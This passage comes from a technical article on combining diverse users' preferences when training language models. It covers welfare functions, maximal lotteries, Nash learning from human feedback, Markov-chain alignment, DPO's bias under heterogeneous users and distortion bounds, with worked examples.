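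If every group has equal weight, splitting one group in two doubles its influence on the average. Weighting by population prevents this. Splitting a group doesn't affect maximin either if the two halves have the same preferences, but maximin ignores group size. In the earlier example, if the minority shrank from 30% of users to 1%, maximin would still choose C over A and halve the utility of the other 99%. The population-weighted Nash product would switch from B to A once the minority fell below about 14%.

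An extreme group can also determine the choice by valuing every response very little. Suppose a third group gives A, B and C utilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01. This group is the worst off whichever response the developer chooses, so maximin picks B, which the group prefers to A by only 0.01. The other groups' preferences have no effect.

Ramesh and colleagues concede that maximin may be too conservative and reduce average performance, and they explore a compromise between the worst-case and ordinary objectives. A moderate value of $\rho$ has a similar effect. The developer could also guarantee every group a minimum utility and maximise the average above that level. Maximin is easiest to defend where a bad response does serious harm, as with the students who need to hear about grants, because a small group may have no other protection. That argument is much weaker for matters of style. Someone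 must also decide whose preferences are legitimate, and Zhong and colleagues leave that decision outside their method.

### Comparing utilities between people

So far, the example has assumed that a utility of 0.5 means the same for both groups. It may not, and the results are sensitive to the assumption:

| Welfare function | Original choice | Minority's utilities doubled | 1 added to minority's utilities |
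|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A | B | A |
| Nash product | B | B | A |
| Maximin | C | B | A |

Neither change affects how the minority ranks the responses or any mixture of them. Zhong and colleagues explain that, within the power-mean family, only the average is unaffected by where each group's scale starts, and only the Nash product is unaffected by the size of each group's units. Maximin requires both the starting points and the units to be comparable across groups.

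This matters for trained reward models because Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores, so each group's zero point is arbitrary. In MaxMin-RLHF, that zero point can determine which group counts as the worst off. Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to every group's reward to keep it positive, and note that a different constant may lead to a different policy. In the example, adding 1 to both groups' utilities changes the option with the highest Nash product from B to A. Comparisons may still reveal the size of the units, depending on how reliably users choose.

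A common remedy is to measure each group's gain over a fallback, for instance what it gets from the starting model, and to multiply the gains. The result no longer depends on zero points or units, but it does depend on the fallback. Park and colleagues use a different family of welfare functions,

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big),$$

where $r_i$ is user $i$'s reward. It runs from the minimum (as $\alpha\to-\infty$) through the average ($\alpha=0$) to the maximum. Adding one constant to all rewards leaves the choice unchanged. Adding a constant to a single user's reward, however, has the same effect as changing that user's weight, except when $\alpha=0$.

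*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids comparing utilities between users by using only each user's ranking of whole policies. It measures how good a policy is for a user by the share of all possible policies that the user values less. With three responses, every policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are always giving A, always giving B and always giving C, and shares of policies are shares of the triangle's area. The majority values always giving B above 60% of all policies, and the minority values it above 75%. The *max-quantile* rule chooses the policy that makes the lowest share for any user as high as possible. Here it gives B about 93% of the time and A about 7%, a mixture that each group values above 65% of policies. Doubling one group's utilities or adding a constant to them does not change the result.

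For tasks with many steps, Alamdari and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, and measure shares of policies by volume in that space. They prove that, however many users there are, some policy ranks above at least $1/e$ (about 37%) of all policies for every user. The policy at the space's centre of mass achieves this, because any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex shape leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. No higher guarantee is possible in general. If each of many users objects to a different response, any policy must give at least one of those responses with at least average frequency, and only about 37% of policies are worse for the user who objects to it.

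Alamdari and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of five warehouses with one inspector, who could visit one warehouse at a time. In one version, each of five users cared about a different warehouse. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality, the max-quantile rule and a version of the Borda count both scored about 0.02, while maximin scored 0.29 and the average 0.44. But the researchers applied the rules to penalties with randomly different scales and converted everyone to a scale from 0 to 1 only when measuring inequality, which put maximin and the average at a disadvantage because they depend on scale. They did not test the simpler remedy of converting everyone to that scale before applying maximin or the average.

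Language models would be a harder case. Alamdari and colleagues say their methods need further advances to handle more than thousands of users, situations or actions. Almost all policies over possible texts would produce gibberish, so any competent model would rank near the top for everyone. The developer could restrict the comparison to a short list of sensible responses, but then near-duplicates would affect the result again. Adding a paraphrase of C to the example raises B's percentile for the majority from 60% to 84% and lowers it for the minority from 75% to 56%. The max-quantile rule then stops including A in the mixture and gives C or its paraphrase about 19% of the time.

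Percentiles still involve some comparison between people, because the rule treats the same percentile as equally good for everyone. Like the Borda count, it therefore ignores how strongly people feel. Utilities would reflect strength of feeling, but only if the developer could measure them.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject a premise that all these methods share. They dispute that preferences adequately represent human values, that rational people simply maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that AI systems should therefore aim to satisfy them. In Sun and colleagues' summary of the objection, preference-based methods oversimplify values, which can change over time and may have no common measure. If a user cannot weigh honesty against kindness on one scale, the utility that a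 reward model assigns to that user does not represent anything, and no choice of welfare function can correct this.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow normative standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. They want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate and agree on these standards. Under this approach, different systems could follow different standards, and a medical assistant would have to give accurate information even if most users preferred reassurance.

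The proposal suits cases where people agree on what a role requires. Where they disagree, for example on how an assistant should discuss abortion, they still need a way to decide, and requiring unanimity would give every participant a veto. They would then use social choice methods to select standards instead of individual responses. That may be an easier problem, since a short list of proposed standards resembles the fixed list of candidates that voting theory assumes, and participants could debate the list before they vote.

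## Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Welfare functions require a utility for every group, but pairwise choices don't determine the zero point of those utilities. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) requires only the population preference $P(y \succ y')$ for each pair of responses. Its advantage is greatest when preferences form a Condorcet cycle, which no set of scores can represent.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no two responses tie, some set of scores agrees with every majority exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. Every longer cycle also contains a cycle of three responses, so it is enough to study cycles of three.

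### A maximal lottery worked out by hand

Suppose users rank three responses as follows:

| Users | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | a | b | c |
| 35% | b | c | a |
| 25% | c | a | b |

Then $a$ beats $b$ by 65% to 35%, $b$ beats $c$ by 75% to 25%, and $c$ beats $a$ by 60% to 40%. The average win rates are 52.5% for $a$, 55% for $b$ and 42.5% for $c$, so the Borda count picks $b$. Bradley–Terry training gives $b$ a lead of about 0.07 points over $a$. If the starting model produces the three equally often, optimisation with $\tau=0.01$ then yields a policy that answers $b$ more than 99% of the time, although 65% of users prefer $a$ to $b$.

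Any other fixed answer would face the same complaint, since each response loses to one of the others. A random choice among them can avoid it. The *margin matrix* $M$ lists the majority margin of each row's response over each column's:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| **b** | −0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **c** | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |

A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution $p$ over responses whose expected margin is at least zero against every distribution $q$:

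$$\sum_{y,y'} p(y)\,q(y')\,M(y,y')\;\ge\;0.$$

In this example it gives $a$ 50% of the time, $b$ 20% and $c$ 30%. Since $q$ is only a mixture of single responses, it is enough to check the lottery against each response in turn:

- Against $a$: $0.2\times(-0.3)+0.3\times0.2=0$
- Against $b$: $0.5\times0.3+0.3\times(-0.5)=0$
- Against $c$: $0.5\times(-0.2)+0.2\times0.5=0$

No rival can beat the mixture on average. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. $a$ gets half the probability because only $c$ beats it, and $b$ beats $c$ by a large margin, so a little $b$ in the mixture is enough to offset $c$'s advantage over $a$.

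The probabilities therefore do not measure levels of support. Suppose 10% of all users switch their ranking from $c,a,b$ to $c,b,a$. The margin of $a$ over $b$ falls to 0.1, but the lottery now selects $a$ more often than before, with probabilities of 62.5% for $a$, 25% for $b$ and 12.5% for $c$.

### The lottery as a game between policies

The same distribution solves a zero-sum game. Two players each choose a distribution over responses, and the first receives the expected margin while the second receives its negative. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn in the 1980s, and note that later researchers rediscovered it under other names.

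Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, brought this kind of game to language models. They first train a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how likely a randomly drawn user is to prefer the first. They then look for the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that users prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. For a single prompt this is the maximal lottery. Since $P(y\succ y')=\tfrac12+\tfrac12M(y,y')$, the win rate is half the expected margin plus a constant, and the same distribution maximises the worst case of both. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the equivalence survives when some users are indifferent, provided those users choose at random. A habit of picking whichever response appears first would break it, so the developer should randomise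 the order.

In practice both policies pay a KL penalty:

$$P_\tau(\pi\succ\pi')=P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Working out each player's best reply shows that the equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi^*)/\tau}.$$

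This resembles the formula for ordinary reward training, with a response's win rate against the finished policy in place of its reward. In the example, if $\tau=0.1$ and the starting model gives the three responses equally often, the equilibrium is about 44% $a$, 32% $b$ and 24% $c$, which lies between the starting model and the lottery.

Another advantage of the preference model, as Munos and colleagues point out, is that $P(y\succ y')$ is the same however the developer samples the pair. A response's reward, by contrast, depends on which responses it was compared with in training, as the varying share of green answers showed in the colour example. With limited data, the estimate of $P(y\succ y')$ will still be worse for pairs unlike those in the dataset, and the KL penalty makes the result depend on the starting model again.

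### Small shifts in the population

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also reflects diversity better than a reward model does. In their example, one group always prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, a second always prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, and a third always prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$. On every other pair, each group splits evenly. The table compares the two methods, without KL penalties, for two slightly different populations:

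| Sizes of groups 1, 2 and 3 | Reward training | NLHF: share of $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 35%, 35% | Always $y_1$ | 35%, 35%, 30% |
| 36%, 32%, 32% | Always $y_2$ | 32%, 32%, 36% |

When the population's preferences shift by a few percentage points, the reward-trained policy switches completely, while the equilibrium shifts by about the same amount as the population. That stability is useful when the developer has only a sample of users.

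The link with diversity is weaker than it looks, though. The size of group 1 determines the probability of $y_3$, a response that group has no view on. When group 1 grows from 30% to 36%, its favoured response, $y_2$, becomes less common.

The smooth movement also lasts only as long as the cycle. In the earlier example, if $a$'s lead over $b$ shrinks to zero while the other margins stay fixed, the lottery approaches 71% $a$ and 29% $b$. As soon as $b$ leads $a$, it beats both rivals and gets all the probability. A KL penalty smooths this jump, but the change is still steep if the penalty is small.

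### Training towards the equilibrium

With three responses and known margins, a computer can find the lottery by linear programming. A language model has too many possible responses for that, so training has to approach the equilibrium step by step. The obvious method, repeatedly replacing the current policy with the best reply to it, never converges when preferences form a cycle, because the best reply to $b$ is $a$, to $a$ is $c$, and to $c$ is $b$ again.

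An old remedy, fictitious play, trains each new policy against the average of all earlier ones. The average converges to the equilibrium even if the individual policies keep cycling. This *average-iterate* convergence is awkward for language models because the developer would have to store every intermediate model and choose one at random for each answer. Algorithms with *last-iterate* convergence avoid the problem because the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium. Cai and colleagues classify SPO and SPPO as average-iterate methods, and INPO and COMAL as last-iterate methods.

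Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, also has last-iterate convergence. It adapts *mirror descent*, a method that multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its payoff. With step size $\eta$, one round goes as follows:

1. Mix the current policy with the starting model, $\tilde\pi_t\propto\pi_t^{\,1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\eta\tau}$.
2. Find each response's win rate against this mixture.
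3. Set the next policy to $\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)}$.

The worked example starts with equal probabilities, and the first round shifts probability towards $b$, which has the best average record. As $b$ becomes more common, $a$'s win rate rises, and later rounds shift probability to $a$. Including the starting model in the opponent mixture damps these swings. *Self-play*, the more common choice, uses only the current policy as the opponent.

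Munos and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds, with suitable step sizes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_T)\;\le\;\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

This bound is reassuring in theory but weak for small penalties. With $\tau=0.1$ it takes about 800 rounds to fall to 1, and with $\tau=0.01$ it takes about 80,000. The proof also assumes exact updates to the probability of every response, whereas training a real model updates shared parameters from samples.

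A developer can measure progress with the *duality gap*, which Cai and colleagues define as the highest payoff any rival can get against the policy minus the lowest payoff the policy can get against any rival. The gap is zero only at an equilibrium. In the example, always answering $b$ has a gap of $0.65-0.35=0.30$, while choosing evenly among the three answers has a gap of about 0.07. For a language model, however, finding the best rival is itself a training problem.

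Munos and colleagues tested several opponents on a task of summarising online posts. They used PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, to compare the results:

| Training method | Wins against the starting model | Wins against the reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward training | 99% | – |
| Best reply to the starting model | 94% | 15% |
| Self-play | 98% | 49% |
| Nash-MD, opponent mixed with a little of the starting model | 98% | 60% |

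The second row shows the danger of training against a fixed opponent. The policy beat that opponent 94% of the time but lost badly to a stronger one. Munos and colleagues do not take the last row as proof that NLHF is better, because the reward model and the preference model may have differed in quality. Judging with a single model also reveals little about how either method treats users who disagree.

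Maura-Rivero and colleagues did test disagreement, in a much simpler setting. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons for each population. With the five people from the earlier colour example, the model trained with SPO almost always answered blue, whether or not green was an option. The reward-trained model answered blue when there were two colours and red when there were three. In a symmetric cycle, the SPO model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the reward-trained model settled on green, which had no more support than the others. The experiment shows that training can reach the lottery when there are three one-word answers. Open-ended responses are a harder test, because the strongest competing responses have to be found by sampling from the policy.

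### What the equilibrium guarantees

If there is a Condorcet winner, the unpenalised equilibrium gives it every time, because any policy that sometimes gave another response would have a negative margin against the winner. A policy that always gives one response can be an equilibrium only if nothing beats that response. When there is neither a Condorcet winner nor a tie, the equilibrium must therefore mix responses, and Liu and colleagues note that it mixes at least three.

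Liu and colleagues prove a broader guarantee, that the equilibrium uses only responses from the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. The equilibrium may still leave out some members of the set. In one of their examples, all four responses belong to the set, but the lottery chooses three of them with probability one third each and never chooses the fourth, although two thirds of users prefer the fourth to one of those three.

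Responses that the lottery never picks cannot affect the probabilities of the others, which is why green made no difference in the experiment. Arrow's independence condition is stronger, and maximal lotteries do not meet it in its original form. In the worked example, removing $c$ raises the probability of $a$ from five sevenths to one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by the economists Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to random choice.

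Exact duplicates do no harm either. If a second copy of $c$ joins the example, the two copies share its 30%. Halpern and colleagues warn that *approximate* copies can change the lottery, however close they are. Suppose $d$ beats $e$ by 51% to 49%, so the lottery always gives $d$. Now add $d'$, a slight improvement on $d$:

| Users | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | d′ | d | e |
| 49% | e | d′ | d |
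| 2% | d | e | d′ |

Nearly everyone prefers $d'$ to $d$, but $e$ beats $d'$ by 51% to 49%, which completes a cycle. The lottery now selects $e$ 96% of the time. This can only happen when the original contest between $d$ and $e$ is close, because if $d$ had a clear lead, its near-copy $d'$ would also beat $e$.

All these guarantees assume accurate preferences, and a developer has only a learned estimate. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask how far the payoff can depart from the true preference before the guarantees fail. They replace $P(y\succ y')$ with $\Psi(P(y\succ y'))$ for some function $\Psi$ and prove three conditions, the last two for functions that are continuous at $\tfrac12$:

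| Guarantee | Condition on $\Psi$ |
|---|---|
| Always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one | $\Psi(t)\ge\Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t\ge\tfrac12$, and $\Psi(t)<\Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t<\tfrac12$ |
| Also mixes if there is none | In addition, $\Psi(t)+\Psi(1-t)\ge2\Psi(\tfrac12)$ |
| Uses only the Smith set | In addition, $\Psi(t)+\Psi(1-t)=2\Psi(\tfrac12)$ |

The first condition is mild. A preference model can get the size of every majority wrong and still lead to the Condorcet winner, as long as it correctly predicts which response each majority prefers and predicts an even split when it compares a response with itself. The last condition requires the model's predictions for the two orders of a pair of responses to add up to 1, and Shi and colleagues say that several preference models in use do not ensure this. Averaging the predictions from both orders would fix it.

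The choice of $\Psi$ still affects the mixture. Log-odds payoffs, which also meet all three conditions, change the mixture in the worked example only slightly, to 52% $a$, 19% $b$ and 29% $c$. A payoff that depends only on which response wins gives each response a probability of one third.

### How likely cycles are

If cycles are rare, NLHF will usually pick a single response, much as training on majority labels does. Liu and colleagues study what happens when a few labelers rank many responses. In the simplest case, each labeler's ranking is random, with all orders equally likely. For any fixed number of labelers from three upwards, the probability of at least one cycle then approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses $n$ grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero, at a rate of about

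$$n^{\,1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil}$$

for $m$ labelers, apart from logarithmic factors. With three labelers this is $1/\sqrt n$, so a hundred times as many responses make a Condorcet winner roughly ten times less likely.

Liu and colleagues obtain the same rate when some responses are better than others. In this version, which they call the Luce model, each response has a weight $\lambda$. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. Liu and colleagues conclude that NLHF will usually mix and so preserve minority preferences.

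That conclusion goes too far, because the cycles in the theorem come from having few labelers. Under the Luce model, a labeler ranks $y_i$ above $y_j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If the weights differ, a large enough population has no cycles, and the response with the greatest weight is the Condorcet winner. A policy that mixed because of the theorem's cycles would be reproducing sampling noise. A preference model trained on many users and similar prompts should average much of that noise away.

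A simulation by Liu and colleagues gives a lower figure for whole populations. They divided the population at random among the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. Real preferences are more structured. For example, if responses differ only in length and each user prefers responses closer to their own ideal length, majorities cannot form a cycle. Cycles need at least two considerations that users weigh differently, such as accuracy, warmth and brevity, so they are more plausible for long, open-ended answers than for yes-or-no questions. Only data on the same users judging the same responses would show how common cycles are.

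### Narrow majorities and strong feelings

When 51% of users prefer one response and 49% prefer the other, the unpenalised equilibrium gives the majority's response every time. A society split almost evenly over abortion therefore gets one side's answer. Deep disagreement alone does not make NLHF mix responses. It mixes them when majority preferences conflict with each other, so a population with even a weak cycle of preferences about colours gets varied answers.

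Xiao and colleagues, who described preference collapse, propose *preference matching* as a fairer target. When users' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the target policy is $\pi^*(y)\propto e^{r(y)}$, which would reproduce the 51–49 split. Shi and colleagues ask whether any choice of payoffs could make this policy the equilibrium. They require the payoff for two different responses to be a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, since comparisons can reveal that ratio. The payoff for two identical responses must be constant, and neither payoff may depend on the number of possible responses. They prove that no payoff rule meeting these conditions makes the target policy the only equilibrium for every possible target.

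The restriction on the number of responses is essential. If the developer knows that there are $n$, the payoffs

$$\alpha_{ij}=-\frac{\pi^*_j}{\pi^*_i}\;\;(i\ne j),\qquad \alpha_{ii}=n-1$$

do produce the target. With two responses and a 51–49 target, the first player gains 1 for giving the same response as the opponent and loses about 1 for giving a different one, so the best strategy is to be unpredictable in the right proportions. Nobody can count the possible responses of a language model, which makes this solution impractical.

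The theorem covers games without a KL penalty, and adding one changes the result. When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of users' choices equal differences in reward, and a penalised game with log-odds payoffs has the same solution as ordinary reward training. A developer can therefore match preferences by setting $\tau=1$, but an uneven starting model and noisy labels cause the same difficulties as before. Shi and colleagues also note that nobody yet knows how to define the target for preferences that do not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

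Like the Borda count, the lottery does not account for how strongly users feel. Suppose 51 users value $x$ at 0.6 and $y$ at 0.5, while 49 value $x$ at 0 and $y$ at 0.9. Average utility is 0.31 for $x$ and 0.70 for $y$, but if everyone chooses the response they prefer, the lottery always selects $x$. Users' choices can reflect intensity when people choose less consistently between responses they value almost equally. Under that assumption, NLHF achieves the best possible worst-case bound on average utility, as the next section explains.

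A drawback of mixing is that one user may get different answers to the same question. That may be welcome when the user wants story ideas, but when users ask whether to see a doctor, a developer would probably prefer to break the cycle by some rule and give everyone the same advice.

### A Markov chain in place of the game

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that NLHF prepares for a worst-case opponent, which may be too pessimistic a goal for a language model. They propose *Markov Chain from Human Feedback* (MCHF), which repeatedly revises a response. From the current response $z$, the next response is $y$ with probability

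$$T(z\to y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(P(y\succ z)-\frac12)/\tau}.$$

Responses that users prefer to the current one are more likely to replace it. After many revisions, the probability of each response settles at a fixed value that does not depend on the starting response. These probabilities form the *stationary distribution*, which is the trained policy. Koriyama and Liang also allow other measures of preference in the exponent, such as log-odds.

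Koriyama and Liang prove that the distance to the stationary distribution shrinks by at least a constant factor with each revision. Convergence is faster when a single score nearly explains the preferences, and in that case MCHF and NLHF also give almost the same result. The first round of either method approximates training on a reward equal to a response's average advantage over the starting model's output. The second round adds most of the correction for cycles, so they suggest that two rounds may be enough when each one is expensive. Their simulation with 20 responses supports the approximation.

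The methods differ more when cycles are strong. In the worked example, with $\tau=0.1$ and an even starting model, the chain settles at about 38% $a$, 34% $b$ and 28% $c$, compared with 44%, 32% and 24% for NLHF. As $\tau$ shrinks, the chain nearly always moves from $a$ to $c$, from $c$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $a$, so it spends a third of the time on each response regardless of the margins.

Koriyama and Liang's chain can even give a Condorcet winner almost no probability. Take three equal groups whose rankings of $d$, $e$ and $f$ form a cycle, with each response beating the next by two to one. In each group, 51% of users rank a fourth response, $g$, above all three and 49% rank it below them. With $\tau=0.01$ and an even starting model, NLHF gives $g$ about 48% of the time, and smaller penalties bring this close to 100%. The chain gives $g$ about three times in ten million. It keeps moving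 round the cycle, where each step has a two-thirds majority, and almost never moves to $g$, which has a majority of only 51%.

In return, MCHF can revise an answer while the user waits. Koriyama and Liang give an example with three annotators whose preferences form a cycle, where one annotator keeps asking for new responses until their favourite appears. Independent draws from the NLHF policy take three attempts on average, while a version of the chain that always moves to the response most preferred over the current one takes two. But the chain takes fewer attempts in this example because it doesn't repeat a rejected answer. Offering the three responses in random order, without repeats, would also take two attempts on average and would need no preference data.

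## What comparisons reveal about users' welfare

In the earlier example about strength of feeling, the lottery chose $x$, which 51 users preferred by 0.1, over $y$, which 49 preferred by 0.9, because every user always picked their favourite. Real users are less consistent when two responses are close, and that inconsistency carries information. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and user $i$ chooses $y$ over $z$ with probability

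$$P_i(y\succ z)=\sigma\big(\beta\,[u_i(y)-u_i(z)]\big),$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer random choices. With $\beta=5$, the 51 users pick $x$ only 62% of the time, while the 49 pick $y$ 99% of the time. Now $y$ wins 68% of all comparisons, so NLHF chooses it, and it is also the better response on average. Noise in users' answers can therefore help a method find the response with the highest average utility, but it does not always do so.

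### Equal win rates, unequal welfare

Consider two populations, again with $\beta=5$:

| Population | Share of users | Utility of $a$ | Utility of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 68% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 32% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 68% | 0.2 | 0 |

In both populations, $a$ and $b$ each win half of their comparisons. But in the first, the average utility is 0.32 for $a$ and 0.14 for $b$, and in the second these values are swapped. A developer who sees only one choice per user cannot tell which population produced the data, however many users take part.

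The logistic curve causes this because it flattens as the gap in utility grows. Users in the 32% group have five times as much at stake as the others, but they pick their favourite 99% of the time, compared with 73% for the others. That is 49 percentage points above an even split, compared with 23, so they have only about twice the influence. If choice probabilities rose in a straight line with the gap in utility, average win rates would reveal average utilities. *The Sign Estimator*, a paper on training with users who disagree, likewise finds that the standard approach can give weak or uncertain preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

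Asking everyone the same question twice does not distinguish the two populations. In both, 36% of users pick $a$ both times, 36% pick $b$ both times and the rest change their answer. Asking twice measures how much users differ, but when they split evenly, it doesn't show which side cares more. Asking a third time would distinguish the populations, since 33% of users pick $a$ all three times in the first and 27% in the second, but few annotators would tolerate answering the same question three times.

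*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result that no method can reliably learn how responses rank by average reward from anonymous comparisons when there are two or more responses and two or more types of user. Earlier work by Siththaranjan and colleagues and by Procaccia and colleagues proved the same for particular models of choice.

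### Why DPO does not maximise average reward

Suppose the developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across users, less the usual KL penalty. That policy is

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}_i[r_i(y)]\Big),$$

where $r_i$ is user $i$'s reward, in units that make $\beta=1$. DPO inverts a formula of this kind to express reward gaps in terms of the policy, then fits the policy to users' choices. As Shirali and colleagues show, the second step goes wrong when users differ. DPO treats the population's choice rate as $\sigma$ of the average gap, but the data contain the average of $\sigma$ of each user's gap. What comes out is the Borda ranking, as in ordinary reward training.

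Their example is about the length of summaries, with three equally common types of user:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they beat both short and long ones in 50.3% of comparisons. If the starting model writes each length equally often and $\tau=0.01$, this small lead is enough that a model trained with DPO would write medium summaries about 64% of the time, while $\pi^*$ would almost never write one.

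Shirali and colleagues tested how unstable the Borda ranking is on real opinions by estimating rewards for the answer options to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the ranking on 306 of the questions and the winner on 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from one set of options to another was enough to change the ranking. Average reward does not depend on how often options appear. Survey options are few and distinct, so these results are weak evidence of how often the ranking of chatbot responses would change.

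The average is a disputable target. Shirali and colleagues defend it by generalizing the earlier point about arbitrary zero points. Among all rules that combine the rewards one response at a time, only a weighted average ranks responses the same way wherever the zero points are set. This is a good reason to distrust the other rules when comparisons are the only data, but it does not make the average fairer.

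### Linking labels to the people who gave them

Knowing that the same person gave two labels already helps. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to correct DPO. If $\Delta_i$ is user $i$'s reward gap between two responses and $\bar\Delta$ the average gap, then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_i[\sigma(\Delta_i)]\;\approx\;\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_i).$$

Ordinary DPO keeps only the first term. To estimate the variance in the second term, the developer trains a model to predict how often one person gives a particular pair of answers. The developer can then use that model to compute the between-user part of the variance in labels, the same quantity that repeated questions measure, and convert it into a variance of rewards.

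In a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the corrected version favoured those with the highest average reward. The correction is an approximation, and it cannot distinguish between $a$ and $b$ above, because both populations produce the same pairs of answers to that question.

A developer who can get a label from every type of user on every comparison can learn $\pi^*$ exactly, given enough data. The trick is to keep only the comparisons on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that everyone prefers $y$ to $z$, as opposed to everyone preferring $z$ to $y$, are

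$$\prod_i\frac{\sigma(\Delta_i)}{\sigma(-\Delta_i)}=\exp\Big(\sum_i\Delta_i\Big),$$

so the unanimous labels depend only on the total gap, and hence on the average. The cost is that every comparison with any disagreement goes to waste, and these are the comparisons for which the method was invented. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types this waste is unavoidable for any loss that trains the policy directly and still converges to $\pi^*$. Their suggested way out is to train a separate reward model for each type, average the scores and relabel the data with the result, at the price of training and storing several models.

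Researchers tested the unanimous-label method on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The reward model agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, up from 89.6% with anonymous labels, and agreement for the policy trained directly on the labels rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But to obtain each label, the researchers redrew answers from the three user types until all three matched. Real annotators would have to answer the same question repeatedly, so the gain would require far more labelling than the comparison suggests.

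### How large the loss can be

Even if anonymous choices cannot identify the best response, we can still measure how bad a method's answer could be. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this by *distortion*, a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility.

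In their setting, every user has utilities between 0 and 1 for a fixed list of responses and chooses according to the formula at the start of this section, with the same $\beta$ for everyone. The method sees unlimited comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

once the list of responses is long enough.

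The proof extends the example of $a$ and $b$ to many responses. A minority values one special response at 1 and the rest at 0. The majority values the special response at 0 and every other response at a small amount $h$. For any $h$, some minority size makes every comparison split evenly. The data then give no clue which response is special, and a guess from a long list will nearly always miss it. As $h$ shrinks, the ratio of the special response's average utility to that of any other response rises to the bound.

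NLHF achieves this bound exactly. The Borda count, and therefore reward training without a KL penalty, has a distortion of at most the square of the bound. For large $\beta$, this distortion is at least about $\beta$, which is twice NLHF's.

| $\beta$ | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion, achieved by NLHF | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
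| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

In one example, Gölz and colleagues suppose that a user picks the worst response over the best 1% of the time. That gives $\beta\approx4.6$ and a distortion of about 2.34 for NLHF.

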